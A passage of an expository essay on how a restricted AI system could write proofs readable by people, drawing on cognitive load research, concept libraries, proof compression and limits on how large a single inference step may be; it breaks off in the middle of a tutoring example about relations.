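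A program would need stricter instructions than these. Chen and colleagues also count 15 elements in solving 3x = 9, by adding up the symbols in 3x = 9, 3x/3 = 9/3 and x = 3. The same method gives 16 for a/b = c. If we instead count everything the student has to notice or do, as in the table, 3x = 9 comes to 28 even before she divides nine by three. Solving 3x = 9 is about as hard as solving a/b = c, and the counts of 15 and 28 differ only because of the counting method.

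Some of their other counts are just as hard to reconcile. They count four interacting elements when a student memorises that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, but only one when she memorises sin(A + B) = sin(A)cos(B) + cos(A)sin(B), reasoning that she can remember each part separately. They also count at least 16 in a paragraph about a rare genetic syndrome, one for each idea, although a reader could learn most of the listed symptoms one by one, as students learn chemical symbols.

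Chen and colleagues call the element counts estimates and say that small differences between them are unlikely to show up in experiments, which is why researchers mostly compare materials that differ enormously. A restricted AI could use such a count to tell a step with twenty elements from a step with three, but not a step with five from a step with four.

The total of 28 elements also isn't comparable to a working-memory limit of about four. If the limit applied to the total, no novice could learn to solve a/b = c. According to Chen and colleagues, a novice who has the solution in front of her can attend to a few elements at a time and ignore the rest for now. A useful count for a written proof would therefore include only the elements the reader has to relate at one point in the text.

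The count also depends on the method. In 2018 Ngu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching students to rearrange equations. Students who learned to move a term to the other side and reverse its sign had less difficulty than those who learned to do the same thing to both sides, which involves more elements. But the easier rule doesn't show why the move is allowed, so a system that minimised the count might choose methods that readers can carry out without understanding them.

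### What helps a reader who is new to the material

If a reader has to handle many things at once because she is new to the subject, a writer can try to reduce that number. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, and a few also apply to written proofs and designs.

The best known is the worked example, a problem with its solution written out. A novice who has to solve the problem herself keeps comparing where she is with where she wants to be, tries moves that may lead nowhere, and can't tell which of them matter until she has finished. Studying the solution spares her this work. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies, from primary school to college, and found an average benefit of g = 0.48. Correct examples worked better alone than mixed with incorrect ones. Prompts that asked students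 to explain the steps to themselves reduced the benefit, which is surprising, since teachers often recommend them.

A complete proof is a kind of worked example, so these results favour writing the steps out for newcomers. They are weaker evidence about whether a reader can use the method later. *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term performance than example study* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who had already learned the basics of a task either studied examples or solved practice problems. The two groups did equally well five minutes later, but after a week the problem-solvers did better, even on a fairly complex task. Reading a fully written-out proof may therefore not be enough for a mathematician who wants to apply its idea to a new case.

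The split-attention effect concerns information that a reader has to combine from separate places. Chen and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem with the solution printed below the diagram. The student reads the name of an angle, finds it in the diagram, goes back for the next one, and then rechecks which angle she was trying to find. Chen and colleagues count about eight elements in this process, compared with two when the steps are written on the diagram. A 2018 meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and Ada Cenkci, included in Noetel and colleagues' overview, found an average benefit of g = 0.63 for integrated over separated layouts across 58 comparisons.

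However, Zhang (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, lists three failures to replicate the effect and reports a fourth, from an experiment with 146 university students. Students who saw text and graphics together did no better on retention or comprehension tests, and they rated extraneous load no lower. Presenting them together probably has some benefit for complex material, but a designer shouldn't count on an effect of 0.63.

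The nearest equivalent in a proof is a line that cites Lemma 4.2 when the lemma is nine pages back. Restating the lemma beside that line should help for the same reason. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments mostly tested pictures with words, but restating a lemma takes little effort.

Segmenting means dividing a long presentation into shorter parts. *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect* (Rey, Beege and colleagues, 2019) pooled 56 investigations. Noetel and colleagues report that segmenting improved memory for the material by g = 0.32 and the ability to apply it to new problems by g = 0.36. It also made people spend longer on the material, which may account for some of the benefit. Most of this research used multimedia lessons, and Noetel and colleagues found that good design in general matters more when the presentation sets the pace. Someone reading a proof can already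 stop wherever she likes, so she may gain less from marked pauses.

Some material has too many relations between its elements for a newcomer, even with a good layout. In that case, Sweller advises teaching the elements in isolation first, accepting that the newcomer won't understand them fully, and bringing in the relations once each element is familiar. Pollock and colleagues tried this in an electrical engineering course in 2002. According to *Exploring the pretraining effect in learning classical Chinese reading skills*, the less experienced participants gained more from the preliminary teaching than the more experienced ones. Similarly, in an experiment in which students learned mathematics with a spreadsheet, those who knew little about spreadsheets benefited from learning its main features beforehand. There is less evidence for this method than for worked examples, and it comes mainly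 from single experiments.

Mathematicians do something similar when they put definitions and lemmas before a theorem, though their readers may have to use a new definition before they have practiced with it.

All these averages may be somewhat inflated. The psychologist Richard Mayer, who has worked on the same questions since the 1980s, published 92 articles on learning from words and pictures between 1990 and 2022. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* (2025) puts their average effect at g = 0.37, with slightly smaller effects for each later year of publication. Coherence from one sentence to the next was among the principles with the largest effects, which is encouraging for anyone working with text alone.

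### When help for novices hinders experts

The theory implies that such help should become less useful as the reader learns more. Explaining something she already handles as one item doesn't reduce her load, and she still has to read the explanation and match it against what she knows. Noetel and colleagues give the example of labels on an image of the brain, which may make it clearer for junior doctors but distract senior ones. Psychologists call this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

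Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect in 2025, covering 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports the main results. Learners who knew little did better with more support (d = 0.505), while learners who knew a lot did better with less (d = −0.428). The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, which makes it more relevant to technical writing for adults than to most teaching.

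These figures rule out writing everything for beginners and trusting experts to put up with it. However, they come from learners who took a test afterwards, and an expert checking a proof for errors might want steps that would only slow her down if she were studying it. She can skip the steps she doesn't need, but a reader who gets used to skipping obvious lines may skip a wrong one.

The reversal does not always appear. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students used a computer program about statistics, with or without written explanations. The researchers had made some of them relative experts by adding examples and illustrations to their introductory text. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned, but not when they only had to remember it. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites evidence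 that worked examples of mathematical argument helped students with more prior knowledge the most. Rey and colleagues found that segmenting improved memory more for knowledgeable learners than for novices.

A possible explanation for the segmenting result is that dividing a text gives an expert nothing extra to read, while adding an explanation does. If so, a system could safely use short sections for every reader and would need more information about the reader only to set how much it explains.

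### Disputes over measuring load

The theory depends on cognitive load, which is hard to observe, so most researchers measure it by asking people. Many still use a scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992, on which learners rate their mental effort from one to nine. A rating of seven shows that someone worked hard, or thinks she did, but not whether the subject was difficult or the explanation was poor. A reader who knows little may also misjudge the difficulty because she doesn't notice what she has missed.

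Some researchers measure load from brain signals instead. *Which ERP components are effective in measuring cognitive load in multimedia learning?*, a meta-analysis, found that the brain's electrical responses differ with load, with an effect size of r = 0.39 in studies that compared two levels of load and 0.56 in studies that compared three. This is some evidence that load is more than an opinion, but the electrical response alone doesn't show whether a bad layout or a hard theorem caused the effort.

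The types of load have been hard to separate in theory as well. In 1998 Sweller and his colleagues added a third type, germane load, for effort that goes into learning rather than into coping with a bad presentation. Critics objected that the theory could now explain any result, because extra effort reported by students could be called germane if they learned more and extraneous if they learned less.

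The standard explanation of the split-attention effect is that an integrated layout helps by reducing extraneous load. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed the studies that had measured load. According to Zhang, most of these studies could not confirm the explanation. Schroeder and Cenkci suggested that integrated layouts encourage germane load instead. Noetel and colleagues point out that Schroeder and Cenkci counted how many results went each way without pooling them, and that the effect sizes suggest lower extraneous load. The specialists agree that integrated layouts help on average, but not on which load they change.

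Sweller and others replied by simplifying the theory. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, which Sweller co-wrote in 2018, adds together only intrinsic and extraneous load, and redefines germane load as the working memory a learner devotes to intrinsic load. It quotes Slava Kalyuga, another cognitive load researcher, who thinks germane load as traditionally defined can't be distinguished from intrinsic load and may be redundant. Dropping germane load as a separate type removes the easiest way to explain a result after the fact.

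Their other reply is to count the elements before the experiment, which fixes the prediction in advance. This is the better answer, but it works only if the counting rule is fixed too. A researcher who can count the same kind of problem as 15 or 28 elements still has a lot of freedom. A program that always counted by the same written rule would remove that freedom and test the theory more severely than its supporters usually have.

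Even a consistent count may leave out part of the difficulty. Educational researcher Ton de Jong made this point with an experiment by Klahr and Robinson on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks of different sizes between three pegs. Children found it considerably harder to finish with a disk on every peg than with all the disks on one, although both versions took the same number of moves. A supporter of the theory could answer that a finished tower is a single familiar picture, while disks spread over three pegs make a goal with several parts, which may well be right but explains the result only after the fact.

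De Jong also questioned the claim, common in earlier work on the theory, that teaching cannot change intrinsic load. Chen and colleagues now hold that intrinsic load is constant only for a given learner and given materials, so a teacher can reduce it by changing the task or by teaching the learner something first. An AI that writes proofs can therefore lower the intrinsic load of a step by first teaching the reader a lemma.

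### What a thin model can take from the theory

Cognitive load theory has already been used as a standard for technical output. *An Understandable, Extensible, and Reusable Implementation of the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations Using Modelica* describes a computer model of how nerve cells fire, and its developers used the theory to define "understandable". They wrote for human readers and had no reason to hide anything about people from a machine, but what they took from the theory would fit into a thin model of people.

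A restricted AI could apply this research in two ways. First, it could limit the number of interacting elements at each point when the reader doesn't know them yet, and leave out extra explanation once she does, because it would then hinder her. Second, it could count elements, treating each item in the concept library as one element and adding whatever else the reader must relate at that point. If the count is high, the system can restate a distant result, split the step, or introduce a lemma earlier. Designers would have to specify the counting rule in more detail than Chen and colleagues do, and should base it on what the reader must relate rather than on the symbols on the page.

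The theory doesn't supply a number at which output becomes unreadable. Its counts are reliable only for large differences and, as with chunks, can't be made until someone specifies the reader. Chen and colleagues list 24 definitions of task complexity from earlier research, only two of which take account of what a person already knows. They consider a measure that leaves this out flawed. Their own method relies on teachers' judgement or tests of knowledge. A restricted AI can't make that judgement without learning about its readers, so its designers have to supply a reader profile.

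Errors in the profile matter whether they overstate or understate what the reader knows. If the profile lists algebra she never learned, she faces something like 28 elements where the system counted one. If it omits something she knows, she gets the kind of explanation that made knowledgeable learners do worse. By Tetzlaff and colleagues' figures, that loss is nearly as large as a novice's loss from too little help, so designers can't safely assume that the reader knows nothing.

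## A library of concepts the reader already has

The concept library makes up most of a reader profile. It lists the definitions and results that the system may use without explanation. A library for a second-year mathematics student might include prime numbers, continuous functions and the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. If a proof needs anything else, the system has to define or prove it first.

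New results usually call for new terms, so designers also need rules for adding to the library. One rule can limit the number of new definitions per page, and another can limit their depth. A definition written entirely in library terms has depth 1, and a definition that uses it has depth 2. With limits of, say, two new definitions per page and a depth of three, a thirty-page paper could introduce sixty terms, but the reader would never have to trace a new term back through more than two earlier ones to reach something she knows.

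### How definitions shorten a text

The library affects length more than the other three parameters do, because the savings from definitions multiply. Suppose a first term stands for two basic symbols, a second term for two copies of the first, and so on. The tenth term is one word on the page, but without the definitions it would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 basic symbols, and the twentieth would take more than a million. Decimal notation works the same way with ten in place of two, so seven digits can replace a million tally marks.

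Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this effect in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, built by hundreds of people over several years. They repeatedly replaced every name in an item with what it stands for, including proofs, until only Lean's basic terms were left. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of names. The deepest items rest on about 300 layers, and the longest expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. Some of these layers exist only because of how Lean works, so a mathematician would count fewer.

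The length of an item as written barely depended on its depth in the library. The median was roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols at almost every level. Mathematicians seem to handle growing complexity by adding layers while keeping each item about the same length, as one would expect if a chunk can hold only a few parts.

The choice of library therefore greatly affects length. Suppose expanding each layer of definitions doubles the length, and the library omits the top five layers of what a reader knows. A term from the top layer then takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much space to spell out. With a depth limit of three, the system can introduce its own definitions and cut this by a factor of eight, but the term still takes four times the space it would if the library included it.

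A useful library has to include results as well as vocabulary. When Aksenov and colleagues counted only definitions as names and left out the theorems, the names did little to reduce length.

Some theorems probably have no short proof, whatever concepts the library contains. For example, a long logical formula may be false however we assign "true" and "false" to its variables. Researchers believe that proving this for a typical such formula requires checking essentially every assignment, and 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Aksenov and colleagues point out that no system of definitions could avoid this search unless the computer science conjecture that P is not equal to NP is wrong. If a restricted AI proves such a theorem, people will have to rely on a program to check the proof.

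### Removing the lemmas

A lemma is a result that a proof establishes once and then uses, so it shortens proofs much as a definition shortens expressions. In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in standard logic. We can replace each use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof, and repeat this until no lemmas are left. Logicians call the use of a lemma a "cut" and Gentzen's procedure "cut elimination".

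The resulting proof can be much longer. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) gives a simple example in which a proof splits into two cases, each case splits into two more, and so on d times. If every final case uses the same lemma, removing the lemma means copying its proof 2ᵈ times. According to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, such growth is unavoidable for some statements built only from words such as "and", "or" and "not". When statements can also use "all" and "some", the growth can be far worse.

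Around 1980, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov proved that no tower of exponentials of fixed height limits how much longer a proof can become when its lemmas are removed. A tower of exponentials is a number such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2. Proofs can grow this much because lemmas can be about other lemmas.

Suppose we have a row of dominoes in which each one knocks over the next. The first domino falls, and we want to prove that some distant domino falls too. Without lemmas, we have to go along the row one domino at a time. To go faster, call a jump of m places safe if, whenever a domino falls, the one m places further on also falls. A jump of 1 is safe. If a jump of m is safe, then so is a jump of 2m, because we can jump m places twice. Using this lemma ten times proves that a jump of 1,024 is safe, which saves about a thousand steps.

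Call a number n good if multiplying any safe jump by 2ⁿ gives another safe jump. The number 1 is good because doubling is safe. If n is good then so is 2n, because multiplying by 2ⁿ twice is the same as multiplying by 2²ⁿ. Using this second lemma ten times shows that 1,024 is good, so a jump of 2¹⁰²⁴ places is safe. That number has 309 digits, and a proof without lemmas would need a step for every domino. A third kind of lemma, about good numbers, would add another level of exponentiation in a few extra lines, and we can keep adding kinds.

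*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes an example that the philosopher George Boolos published in 1984. His proof fits on a few pages if it uses a handful of lemmas, but would otherwise be too long to write down in the physical universe.

Ordinary proofs are far less extreme. Aryal examined the claims that authors state and prove inside longer proofs in mathlib, and found that 74% of them are used exactly once. Replacing such a claim with its proof makes nothing longer. Naming repeated parts could halve the length of only 2.1% of mathlib's proofs, although a few proofs with hundreds of nested claims would grow by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ or more if each claim were replaced with its proof. Most of the compression that Aksenov and colleagues measured must therefore come from layers that build up over the whole library rather than from claims inside a single proof. A designer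 gains more from a good starting list than from making the system state more lemmas along the way. Lemmas used only once can still help the reader, who can remember the claim and forget how it was proved.

### Where the list could come from

A school or university syllabus is the obvious starting point. It lists topics in the order students meet them, so it gives a rough idea of what someone at a given stage has seen. But syllabuses are vague, and a program can't determine which techniques an entry like "Techniques of integration" includes. A syllabus also lists what the teacher covered, which may be more than the student remembers.

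Each entry in mathlib has a precise definition and a record of everything it depends on, so a program can calculate how deep a new definition is. However, mathlib has about 250,000 human-written entries, and no reader knows more than a small part of them. Even the people who write mathlib files need little of it at a time. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that the median file uses 1.6% of what it imports.

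A designer also can't identify the important entries by counting citations. The second most cited entry, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which every student of number theory learns, isn't in the top hundred. Lean inserts 74.2% of the links between entries automatically, and a mathematician reading the same proof on paper would never notice most of them.

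Most dictionaries define words in circles, but some learners' dictionaries avoid much of this by restricting the words they use in definitions. The *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English* uses about 2,000. A restricted AI could use a similar list for the ordinary words that connect the concepts in its library.

The designers would probably do best to choose the topics from a syllabus and then match each one to an entry in mathlib. This would take work, because mathlib's contributors state results as generally as they can. A student who knows that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum may not recognise the same theorem stated for compact topological spaces, so the designers would need to add the version she knows.

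### Finding new definitions by machine

When a system adds a term, it can calculate whether the term makes the text shorter. If a fragment of b symbols appears r times, then according to *Direct cognition problem* (2026) naming it saves

(r − 1)(b − 1) − 2

symbols. Naming a ten-symbol fragment that appears five times saves 34 of the original 50 symbols. Naming a fragment that appears only once always costs two. Aryal's test for whether an intermediate claim is worth stating looks different but reduces to the same condition.

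A new term takes a reader more effort than this formula's two symbols of overhead account for, because she has to learn it. Designers could subtract the effort of learning as well. If learning a term took as much effort as reading 50 symbols, a number chosen only for illustration, a fragment that appears twice would need to be at least 54 symbols long to be worth naming, and one that appears eleven times would need to be at least seven.

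Library-learning systems automate the search. They find repeated patterns in a collection of programs or proofs, name the ones that save the most space, and rewrite the collection with the new names. In an example from *babble* (2022), such a system found that a set of drawing programs repeatedly produced scaled polygons and introduced one function for them, reducing the set from 208 elements to 72. An earlier system, DreamCoder, also counts the size of the library, so a new function has to save more space than it takes up.

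Several systems now do this for mathematics. *Twitch* (2026) describes a program that searches the proof of a related theorem for expressions worth abbreviating, such as f(x, x), shortened to g(x), and then steers a theorem prover towards steps that contain them. In *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026), a formula counts as a valuable lemma if its proof helps to compress a large set of other proofs. *DreamProver* (2026) presents a system that carries lemmas from one problem to the next, merging some and discarding others. It also cites a 2025 analysis that found no clear evidence that Lego-Prover, an earlier system with a growing library of lemmas, reused them usefully.

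A system must also choose which texts its new terms should shorten. Most of these systems compress work they have already done, whereas people seem to prepare for future work. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults built black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid from a few basic shapes and operations, and could save anything they had made as a "helper" for later patterns. They averaged about four steps per pattern, compared with about nine for a program that used only the basic pieces, and their solutions stayed short as the patterns grew more complicated.

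In the first experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, and the helpers that people saved most often compressed the whole series about as well as those of an algorithm that looked only at past patterns. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and people's helpers did better than the algorithm's. These results come from one visual puzzle and describe the choices of the group as a whole. The researchers also didn't build a model that predicts future patterns the way they think people do. But a restricted AI could copy the general idea without learning anything about people, if its designers told it which problems they planned to set next and it chose definitions useful for those.

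### How current AI proofs compare

AI systems that write proofs don't reuse much of their own material. Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026. He calculated how much shorter the proofs could be if their authors named every repeated part worth naming, and what share of that shortening the proofs had already achieved. The share was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for mathlib's.

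Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, commands that make Lean find part of a proof itself, because they produce repetitive output that no author could tidy up. In proofs that use no automation, the figures are 55% for OpenAI, 86% for mathlib and 82% for two human research projects. Aryal had an AI agent write the analysis code, but he checked the results against theorems that the measurements must obey and reports the errors he found. His method detects only exact repetitions, so it misses the more common kind of lemma, a general statement applied to different cases.

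*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares whole libraries. It calls a library human-written if people review every contribution, and AI-generated if AI systems write it with little or no line-by-line review.

| Library | Written by | Claims stated inside proofs, per theorem | Share of text in items used exactly once | Items that no other file can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
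| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

The AI systems tended to prove facts inside long proofs, where no other theorem can use them, and to close off many of the results they did state separately. A library's purpose may explain some of this. Mathlib's contributors also keep an archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 claims per theorem, as many as Tau Ceti. But they close off only 3.3% of the items in the archive, so purpose doesn't explain why the AI systems closed off so many. The share of text used once is a weaker sign than it looks, since two of the four AI-generated libraries fall within the human range.

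Other tools clean up proofs after they are generated. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes an AI agent that turns pieces of generated Lean proofs into separate theorems. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model trained to simplify proofs, which cut their length by an average of 87% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and by 57% on problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students. Its developers hope that simplification will make machine proofs readable, but these percentages measure only length. A Lean proof can get shorter because a single automated tactic replaces ten explicit steps, which the reader then has to work out.

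People translating machine proofs into Mizar, an older proof language, ran into this problem when they merged steps wherever the checker allowed it. *Escape to Mizar for ATPs* (2012) reports that merging often gave a better sense of what a proof was about, but that too much of it could make the text as "inhuman" as the original. A person had to judge when to stop merging.

### Invented concepts that mean nothing to people

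A fragment can be worth naming by the formula above and still be useless as a concept. Mathlib includes a proof that a table of numbers called the Cartan matrix of E₈ has determinant 1. By Aryal's count, the proof has 561,653 parts when written out in full, and naming the repeated ones would reduce it to 21,052. But an automated tactic generated the repetitions, so the new names would stand for pieces of a calculation that no mathematician has reason to remember.

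Jiří Vyskočil, David Stanovský and Josef Urban had the same trouble with a program they wrote to compress proofs by inventing definitions. According to *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025), mathematicians would rarely find the program's definitions interesting, and new definitions take readers effort to learn. A system that looks only for the greatest compression may also reject a more intuitive function that would apply more widely, as *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) points out. Researchers seldom test whether people can read the result. *Leroy* (2024), which describes a system that finds reusable functions in Python code, measured only compression and left readability for later.

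*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that AI systems exploring mathematics should look for areas where definitions allow a lot of compression, because these are most likely to be fruitful and possible to explain. This is plausible advice about where to look, since all the mathematics people have built so far seems to compress well, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular repeated fragment deserves a name.

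Designers could allow a new term only when the system can define it from a few library concepts and state at least two results about it that don't mention the current proof. A fragment of a calculation would usually fail this test, although a capable system might find pointless results that let it pass. Designers could also ask mathematicians to approve each new term, but that is the kind of human feedback they were trying to avoid.

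### What readers can do with the entries

A reader may know a concept by name without being able to use it. A student can often recite that a set is compact if every collection of open sets covering it contains a finite collection that still covers it. When she reads "by compactness, finitely many of these intervals are enough" in a proof, she may still have no idea why.

A better entry would list what the reader can do with a concept as well as its definition. For compactness, the uses might be choosing a finite subcover and concluding that a continuous function has a maximum. The system could then use compactness in these ways without comment and explain any other use. Such a library takes much longer to write, but designers could take the uses from the exercises in the textbook that the syllabus follows.

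Readers also know different concepts. In the pattern-building experiments, everyone saw the same patterns in the same order, and nearly everyone saved helpers. Their helpers overlapped a good deal but still varied from person to person. Mathematicians who have taken different courses must differ far more. If five readers each know 90% of a list and their gaps are independent, the five have only about 59% of the entries in common. People with similar training tend to have similar gaps, so the real overlap would be larger. A list that suits one reader will still be wrong in places for the next, so designers would do better to let each reader mark the entries she doesn't know than to look for one list that suits everybody.

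A list also doesn't show which ideas belong together. A single step could use five concepts from five branches of mathematics, all in the library, and the reader might never have used any two of them together. She would have to work out how they relate, which is much harder than recalling each one.

A program can't reliably work out the groups from logical dependencies. Li and colleagues grouped mathlib's entries by the folders people put them in, by the names people gave them, and by which entries depend on one another. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the folder and name groups had an agreement of 0.71, but their agreement with the dependency groups was only 0.34. Of the dependencies, 50.9% run between entries in different naming groups. The designers would therefore have to supply the groups themselves. Mathlib's folders would be a reasonable first version, but chapters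 of the reader's own textbooks would be better because they show which ideas she has met together.

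## How long a single step may be

A reader can know every concept in a line and still not see why the line follows from what came before. Logic doesn't limit how long a reader may need to see this, because an inference is valid as long as its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are.

Suppose buses and ferries serve a group of towns. The ferries run both ways, but some buses run only one way. You can get from any town to any other using only buses or only ferries, though which service works may depend on the trip. Then one of the two services must connect all the towns by itself. *Non-Obviousness* (Pelletier et al., 1986) gave the abstract version of this problem as an example of a simple statement whose proof is hard for both people and programs to find.

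Few readers would accept the conclusion without a proof, but the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the ferries don't connect two towns, A and B. Then you can get from A to B and back by bus. Take any other town, C. The ferries can't connect C to both A and B, because they would then connect A to B through C. So you can get from C to A or B by bus, and from there to the other. In the same way, you can get from A to C by bus. So you can travel by bus between any two towns by going through A.

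This proof applies the fact that you can travel "by bus or by ferry" to six different pairs of towns. An AI that writes proofs needs a limit on step length that rejects the one-line version and accepts the longer one. The limit could come from logic alone, from tests of how many people follow a given kind of inference, or from the judgements of tutors.

### Using each premise once

In 1981 the logician Martin Davis proposed a definition of an obvious inference, which the computer scientist Piotr Rudnicki developed further in 1987. According to *Generic Automatic Proof Tools*, a theorem is obvious if someone can prove it using each universal premise at most once. A universal premise is a statement about everything of some kind, such as the transitivity of "less than" (for all x, y and z, if x < y and y < z, then x < z). Using this premise once means choosing one set of values for x, y and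 z.

Now suppose that a < b, b < c and c < d, and we want to conclude that a < d. If we use transitivity only once, x has to be a and z has to be d, so we need some y with a < y and y < d. If we choose b, we need b < d, which isn't among our premises. If we choose c, we need a < c, which isn't there either. With two uses the proof is easy:

1. a < c, because a < b and b < c.
2. a < d, because a < c and c < d.

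Under Davis's definition, the writer has to put a < c on its own line. A chain of ten such inequalities would take nine lines, although most readers would accept the result at a glance.

The proof language Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec designed in 1973, limits how complicated a single step may be. A writer justifies a line by naming earlier results after the word "by", and a program checks that the line follows from them. According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the designers wanted the program to accept inferences that were neither too strong nor too simple for human understanding. If a step is too complicated for the program, the writer has to break it up.

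The current program allows more than Davis's definition in some ways. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (Carneiro, 2023) describes how it works. The program assumes that the line is false and looks for a contradiction with the results the writer named. First it replaces some defined terms with their definitions and splits the problem into cases. Then it groups together terms known to be equal, using arithmetic and simple algebra, so a writer can use (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 without comment. Finally it tries the universal premises one at a time, then in pairs, and then stops. Carneiro had to work this out from the source code because Mizar has no written specification, so the program itself determines what counts as a Mizar proof.

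Changing the checker also changes the proofs. *Computer aided reasoning* compares two Mizar proofs of the same proposition that use the same idea but were written for different checkers. The stronger checker included Davis's definition. The facts a writer may cite matter just as much. *Generic Automatic Proof Tools* gives an identity about sets that is obvious from general rules about sets, but perhaps not from pure logic. If the reader's library includes a lemma about chains of three inequalities, a < d follows in one step from a < b, b < c and c < d.

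Davis's limit needs no information about people, and a program can apply it the same way every time, but it only partly matches what people find obvious. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that inferences obvious to the writer of a Mizar proof are often not obvious to the checker, and vice versa. The limit also doesn't match how much work an inference takes for ordinary theorem provers. *Escape to Mizar for ATPs* describes an inference that takes essentially one application of resolution, a rule many provers rely on, but still fails Mizar's test.

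### Scores from people's answers

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a formal language for describing the things in some subject and how they are related. Programs can derive consequences from an OWL description, and some of these surprise the people who wrote it. Matthew Horridge and his colleagues at the University of Manchester have used an example about films, which in simplified form has four premises:

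- A thing is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or has no violence level other than "high".
- Every R-rated thing is a film.
- Everything that has a violence level is a film.
- No person is a film.

It follows that there are no people. No person is a film, but any person would have to be one. If she has a violence level, she is a film. If she has none, she has none other than "high", so she is R-rated and again a film.

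The proof uses each premise once, so the inference is obvious by Davis's definition. Most people would still have to think about it for some time, because nobody in everyday speech would say that a person without a violence level has "no violence level other than high". The logical limit counts how often a premise is used, regardless of whether people find that use natural.

In 2011 Horridge and his colleagues published a complexity score for such inferences. A program counts features of the premises and the conclusion, such as the number of different kinds of statement and the depth of nesting, and adds penalties for known traps, such as a term that turns out to cover everything. The score is a weighted sum, with weights the researchers set themselves. They tested it on OWL users, who had to decide whether a conclusion followed, and the results broadly supported it. Only the test needs people,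 but the choice of traps draws on a good deal of experience with how people go wrong.

Tu Anh Nguyen and her colleagues at the Open University directly measured the difficulty of individual inference rules. They collected about fifty simple rules by studying several hundred OWL descriptions, and wrote each one as a small problem in English, with invented nouns and verbs so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. People recruited online judged whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and the share who answered correctly was the rule's score.

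In 2013 the same group used these scores to predict how many people would understand an inference that combines two rules. If the chance of understanding one rule doesn't depend on the other, the share of people who understand the combination is the product of the two shares. For example, if 90% of people understand the first rule and 80% the second, about 72% should understand the combination. Nguyen's group tested this method on two-step inferences and found that it worked relatively well.

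The prediction was meant for choosing the easiest of several explanations, and it suits that purpose. It is less useful for deciding where to split a step. Suppose the writer states the intermediate conclusion, so the reader checks two lines instead of one. If the two checks are independent, the chance that she follows both is still 72%, so the calculation shows no benefit from the extra line. To see whether the line helps, a designer would have to measure people's answers with and without it.

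Small errors in the scores also add up over a long inference, as a reader's occasional slips do over a long proof. People could score 50% by guessing, because they only had to say whether the conclusion followed.

### Limits learned from tutors

Tutors often have to judge step length because students leave things out. Schiller, Benzmüller and Van de Veire observed in *Judging Granularity for Automated Mathematics Teaching* that mathematics tutors reject correct steps that are too detailed or too coarse.

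*Proof step analysis for proof tutoring* (Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller, 2008) describes an experiment from a project at Saarland University in Germany, in which human experts acted as the tutoring program. The 37 students spent about two hours each, partly on proofs about relations. The experts were a university lecturer, a schoolteacher and two mathematics graduates with teaching experience. They rated every step for correctness, relevance and size.

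A relation is a set of ordered pairs. The inverse R⁻¹ contains the pairs of R reversed, and the composition R∘S contains (x, y) if, for some z, (x, z) is in R and (z, y) is in S. The students had to prove that (R∘S)⁻¹ = S⁻¹∘R⁻¹. One student went from "(x, y) is in (R∘S)⁻¹" to "(x, y) is in S⁻¹∘R⁻¹" in a single line. The tutor marked this as correct but too coarse, and asked for intermediate steps.

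Schiller and colleagues used a program called Ωmega to fill in the gap. They had it work with whole definitions and theorems, because a single use of the definition of "subset" takes six steps in a standard system of formal logic. The student's line comes to five uses of two definitions:

1. (y, x) is in R∘S, by the definition of inverse.
2. For some z, (y, z) is in R and (z, x) is in S, by the definition of composition.
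3. (z, y) is in R⁻¹, by the definition of inverse.
4. (x, z) is in S⁻¹, by the definition of inverse.
5. (x, y) is in S⁻¹∘R⁻¹, by the definition of composition.

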